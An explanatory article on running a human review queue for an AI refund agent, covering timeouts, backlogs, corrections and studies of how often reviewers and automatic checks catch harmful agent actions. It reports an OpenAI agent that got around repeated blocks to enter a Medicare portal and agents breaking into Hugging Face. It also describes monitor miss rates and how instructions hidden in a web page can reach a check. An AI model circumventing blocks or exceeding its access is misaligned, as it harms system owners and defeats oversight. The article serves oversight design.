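A claim needs a time limit in case the reviewer leaves. In LangChain's product, colleagues can view a reserved item but can't add feedback until the reviewer finishes or the reservation expires. Future AGI's similar product has a default limit of one hour and allows anything from 15 minutes to four hours, according to its guide, *Queues & Workflow*. An hour is too long for the shop. An employee who opens the refund on order 8812 at 14:10 and then goes to lunch would keep colleagues from acting on it until 15:10, ten minutes after the last chance to cancel it.

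### Records that nobody reaches

When a claim expires in Future AGI's product, the item returns to "Pending". A record that nobody ever claims should stay "pending" too. If the software marked old records as "accepted" after a week to empty the queue, the shop would count records as accepted that nobody had reviewed.

Suppose the week's random sample contains 400 records, and employees read 200 of them and find four mistakes, an error rate of 2%. If the software accepts the other 200 automatically, the rate appears to be 1%, so the agent looks better because the staff fell behind. Automatically accepting a refund would also free up part of the 2,000-euro limit.

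For approval queues, AWS recommends timeouts that pass a request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. Refunds in this queue have already gone out, so a safe default can only apply to new ones. The shop could alert a second reviewer when a refund has gone unreviewed for four hours and, after 24 hours, have `choose_route` hold new refunds until somebody has dealt with the old ones. Customers would then have to wait, and a manager is more likely to notice that than a long review queue.

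If the staff can't catch up, a manager can have a random sample of the backlog reviewed and take the remaining records out of the daily queue. The removed records keep the status "pending", and the shop's statistics count them as unreviewed. They also need a final deletion date, because the shop deletes customers' messages 90 days after the verdict, and without a verdict that period never begins.

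### What follows a rejection

At 16:30 the employee opens the record for order 8812 and sees that the order contained a lamp for 14 euros and a shade for 26. Only the lamp arrived cracked, but the agent refunded the whole order. The employee rejects the call with the code `wrong_amount`.

The most urgent task is to check whether the agent is still making this mistake, because it issues another refund every three minutes. A single rejection doesn't always justify stopping the agent, because even a 5% error rate means one wrong refund an hour. Here the agent seems to misunderstand a rule, so the employee sets `choose_route` to hold refunds on orders with more than one item and lets other refunds continue. If the cause were unclear, holding all refunds would be safer. The employee on duty needs permission to hold refunds without a developer, or the mistake will continue until a developer is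 available.

At 14:40 the shop could have cancelled the refund, waited for the payment service to confirm the cancellation, and issued a new refund for 14 euros. By 16:30 it can only either ask the customer to return 26 euros or write that amount off. Writing it off may be better, since the shop's own agent promised the customer 40 euros. The verdict is still "rejected", because it applies to the agent's call and not to the shop's decision about the money.

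The employee then searches for similar calls. If the shop introduced version 14 of the agent at 9:00 that morning, the agent has issued about 150 refunds since then. If 30 of them were for orders with several items, checking those takes 90 minutes. The search has to include refunds that were never in the queue and refunds that colleagues have already accepted, because those colleagues may have missed the same mistake.

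The shop needs to send a correction to anyone who received an email promising the wrong amount, and a person should approve it before it goes out. If the agent has sent Maria's address to a stranger, the shop may also have a legal deadline. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, it has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to inform the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

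Finally, the shop changes the rule that let the refund through, so that `choose_route` holds any refund that exceeds the price of the damaged item. Before relying on the new rule, a developer can run it over last month's records, without calling the tools, and count how many wrong refunds and how many correct ones it would have held. This test only works on records that contain the item prices.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI tested new safeguards in a similar way, by replaying a small set of internal environments in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions. According to the report, OpenAI said the new controls caught far more of these actions. Replaying only known failures can't show how many harmless actions the controls would also stop, so the shop's test needs to include the correct refunds too.

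### Delay in the Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case shows how long it can take to discover an agent's action and notify those affected. News accounts don't mention a review queue, so the case isn't evidence for or against one.

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. He said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal data. A selection rule that covered only payments, emails and deletions might have left out such a task, because the task began as a search for information.

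Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The exact date of the discovery comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal (19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 |
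| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |

Nian and colleagues call the delay between a violation and its determination "audit detection latency". In this case it was 54 days. OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The company began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has conceded that some early signals of the Hugging Face attack "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report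 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Australian government systems hadn't detected the access either, and Albanese said an investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the access might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email.

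Another 30 days passed between discovery and notice. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. At the hearing, Kwon said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The shop should likewise send a short message the same day to a customer whose address went to a stranger, even if nobody knows yet how it happened. Review lag only covers the time up to the verdict, so the shop needs a separate measure of the time until it tells the customer.

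The choice of address added to the delay. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for reports of security weaknesses. Staff check it once a day, and they found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. A shop that depends on outside companies should know in advance whom to call at each one.

OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training and triggers an alarm when they interact with the internet in unintended ways. Kwon said this monitoring was why OpenAI notified the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of a later incident, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. This is one case, and the account is the company's own. By then OpenAI had also decided to notify people before it fully understood an incident, which would shorten the delay even without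 faster detection.

OpenAI's search for similar incidents has been far larger than any a shop would face. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to have its models examine about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed more than 100 organisations. The Straits Times adds that the review goes back to November 2025.

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted the recommendations of its review of the case. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations only call for officials to consider reporting deadlines, and don't yet create a duty or set a start date.

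## How well people catch harmful actions when they review

A review queue protects the shop only if reviewers recognise the mistakes in the records they open. The calculations in the last two sections assumed that they recognise half or all of them, but a large test from August 2026 suggests that the share can be much lower.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic ran the test before it made auto mode, its automatic check of tool calls, the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous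 command did not run, because only the prompt's text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
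| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the commands that were hard for the software to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

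Anthropic sells the product it tested. It gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so the 89% doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. The testers also had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. Still, they were professionals, and six in seven approved the command although the danger was plain.

The study measured how people responded to prompts before an action ran, not how they judged actions in a review queue afterwards. If the shop's reviewers did no better than the people in the study, the agent would have to make 169 wrong refunds before reviewing a 10% sample had a 90% chance of exposing one. If reviewers recognised half of the wrong refunds they saw, that number would fall to 45.

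### What approval rates show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval is more informative, because it shows that users evidently do read and object when they see a whole proposal. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger they notice.

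*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, reports that software practitioners grow less careful over time, click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If the shop raised its 50-euro limit because employees had accepted every refund for a month, it might be mistaking their tiredness for evidence that the agent is reliable.

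According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent could act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, over a similar range of experience. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

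That is closer to flag-for-review than to pre-approval, but an interruption doesn't necessarily catch a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching at the time, and the shop's employee doesn't sit down to review until 16:30.

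Anthropic's announcement of the new default also compares real sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, meant a score of at least 7 out of 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

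These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Users also choose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky work. The comparison agrees with the tester study but can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

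### An experiment in which people did better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model reviewed each action. The third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

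The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. Yan's counts allow a rough estimate of the blocking rates. Participants in the standing-rules group wrote 140 rules, four each, so the group had 35 people and 245 cases of overreach. Of these cases, 148 went ahead, so the group blocked about 40%. The group that judged every action must then have blocked about 60%, and the automatic review about 54%.

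The rules themselves caused little of the damage. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which meant they had to decide later, and a person approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead.

People asked about each action blocked about 60% of the harmful ones in one experiment and 13.6% in the other. The actions, the participants and the automatic checks all differed, and no single difference explains the gap. How often harmful actions came up also differed, and that matters a great deal for a review queue. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, while Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session.

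Research on visual search gives a reason to expect this. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching a series of images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one. Reading refund records is a different task, so applying the result to the queue is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

If reviewers are more likely to miss rare mistakes, they will be worst at catching the ones that matter most. Suppose one refund in 20 is wrong and one email in 1,000 discloses a customer's data to a stranger. A person who reviews only emails, at three minutes each, reads 160 in an eight-hour day and sees a disclosure about once every six working days. The shop can't assume that someone who is good at spotting wrong refunds will also spot the disclosure.

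### Would a later reviewer do better?

Reviewers may catch more harmful actions than people answering permission prompts. A prompt interrupts a person who is trying to finish something else, while the employee at 16:30 has come to review. The employee can also see what an action did. A prompt to run `cleanup.py` looks routine, but the record would show the employee that the script deleted 300 accounts, if the wrapper was able to record the deletions.

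On the other hand, the employee reviews a long run of harmless records, like the testers who had already gone through 50 prompts. The agent doesn't wait for the verdict, so a hurried "accept" has no visible consequence, while a rejection creates work.

No published trial seems to have directly measured how well people catch harmful actions when they review an agent's tool calls after the fact. Such a trial would need to give people a queue of executed actions, most of them harmless, and count how many of the harmful ones they caught. Some similar studies tested whether people notice errors in finished work, rather than harmful actions.

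Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, showed 20 regular users of AI agents replays of completed runs, such as one that screened three CVs for a job, and asked them whether the agent had done the task successfully. The researchers had chosen only runs with errors, so the correct answer was always no. With an ordinary chat view, which contained the request, a list of steps and the output, participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results and assumed that the screening had worked, but the agent had accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe.

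In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the third, half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants spent almost four minutes on each answer. They judged 73% correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with a redesigned one, a difference of two answers in 48. The redesign mainly helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

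In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that failed its checks. Participants readily noticed the failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

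At the shop, the refused refund on order 8821 is a visible failure, so an employee will probably check it carefully. The 40-euro refund on order 8812 is a hidden defect. Only the 14-euro lamp was broken, but the record has the status "succeeded", and an employee in a hurry may take that to mean the refund was correct.

The error-finding rates in these studies are mostly higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. But the participants knew their task was to judge whether the work was correct, and at least half of it was wrong. Errors are harder to catch in a queue where 95% of refunds are fine.

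### Putting the request beside the effect

In a second version of the task, Wu and colleagues added a diagram of the agent's steps, in which participants could open each step and see its inputs and outputs. The share of correct judgements rose from 30% to 65%. The researchers also recorded what participants did before they decided:

| What participants checked | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the researchers could observe | 0 of 3 |
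| The output only | 1 of 10 |
| The diagram only | 0 of 2 |
| The output and the diagram, separately | 4 of 8 |
| One source against another, such as the request against the output | 17 of 23 |

Participants decided for themselves how to check, so the last row may partly reflect more careful people. Still, the review screen can make the comparison easy for everyone. For order 8812 it would show three lines together:

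- Customer: "My lamp from order 8812 arrived cracked."
- Order: lamp 14 euros, shade 26 euros
- Refund: 40 euros

An employee can hardly miss the problem in this form. The record described earlier lacks the item prices, so the developer would have to add them to `facts_on_file`.

The diagram helped most when the error was a missing or misdirected step. When the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, correct judgements rose from one in six to five in six. For the fictional location, they rose only from two in six to three in six. In the hardest task, the agent read the existing customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates, and even with the diagram only two of six participants noticed. The shop's equivalent would be an agent that looks up the delivery date and then ignores it, because the session includes the lookup and so seems in order.

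This bears on the advice to review a whole session at once. The session gives context that a single record lacks, but a sensible-looking sequence can also mislead. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, compared with 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. (Each display came with different tasks, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.)

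The shop could therefore show reviewers the session for context but list the relevant requirements, such as "amount matches the damaged item" and "within 30 days of delivery", next to where they enter each verdict. Neither study compared reviewing sessions with reviewing single calls, so the main reason to group calls is still that it saves reading time.

### Tracing claims to evidence

A reviewer can start with what the agent claimed and work backwards, instead of reading the session from top to bottom. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system for this. Ordinary code first turns the session log into records. A model then groups the records into units, such as a command with its output, and into phases of work. The model also adds labelled links. For example, a "produces" link can run from a command to the file it created, and a "supports" link from that file to a claim in the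 final answer.

Suppose the shop's agent tells the customer in writing that order 8812 is within the returns period. The reviewer would follow the "supports" link to the lookup at 14:01:52 and find the delivery date of 8 September. If the claim had no link, the reviewer would know to look for the date elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues evaluated LEDGER with two case studies, which they reviewed themselves. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data. In the other, it added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and reported a single passing test run at the end. LEDGER's graph separated two test runs, one for the function's main behaviour and one for a later repair for missing nodes, so a reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

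This shows that the graph can contain useful information, but the evaluation had no outside reviewers and did not count detected errors, so it doesn't show that reviewers catch more with the graph. The model may also omit a link or draw a wrong one, which is why the interface keeps the original records available. Given the result on misplaced confidence, a team would do well to test such a display on records with known mistakes before relying on it.

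### Test records and shorter shifts

The shop can copy Anthropic's swapped-prompt method. A manager invents a record of a wrong refund, puts it in the queue and notes whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers reject 24 of 40 such records, the shop can estimate that they catch 60% of mistakes like these, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The shop can then use this estimate in the earlier formulas instead of a guess.

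The estimate holds only for the kind of mistake the manager invents. A refund of 4,000 euros for a lamp is easy to spot, so using it would make the estimate too high. The manager would do better to copy real mistakes that someone discovered late, changing the names and order numbers.

The software has to keep test records out of the agent's error rate and the total of unreviewed refunds. Rejecting one must not trigger a real cancellation or an email to a customer. Employees should know that the queue contains test records, but not which ones, and the manager should tell them the answer after they give their verdict.

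Test records would also make bad records less rare, which might keep reviewers more alert. Research on visual search suggests this, but whether it works for agent records is an open question. Too many test records would take up time that reviewers need for real ones.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence for short shifts than it seems. The testers who had seen many prompts were different people from those who had seen few. Even if the same people did get worse, the cause might be tiredness or an expectation that the next prompt will be harmless like the last 50. A break would help with tiredness but might not change the expectation. Fifty records at three minutes each also take two and a half hours, probably much longer than 50 prompts. The shop can find out whether its reviewers get worse during a shift by placing test records at random early and late in each person's shift and comparing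 the results.

### Automatic first review

If software catches far more than a tired person does, it can read every record first. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a model to check finished runs against them. In 424 customer-service runs in telecoms, retail and air travel, AgentPex found violations that scoring only the outcome would miss. At the shop, one could be a refund of the right amount that the agent issued without looking up the order.

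Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the automatic check. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. At that rate, the shop's 1,200 records a day would produce about five false alarms. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company calls switching to the automatic check "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

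*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the check missed far more than Anthropic's figures suggest, partly because it doesn't examine edits to project files.

The shop can adopt a design choice from Anthropic's check, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for its action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the check. Adding these texts made the check perform worse. A later review needs some tool results, such as the amount refunded, but the wrapper can pass on individual fields and leave out free text. The customer's message is still a risk, as it is when a model writes summaries.

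The automatic review should only decide which records employees read first, since they still need the random sample to find what it misses. The screen should hide the software's rating until the employee has entered a verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks in their redesigned display, some of which were wrong, added to participants' misplaced confidence.
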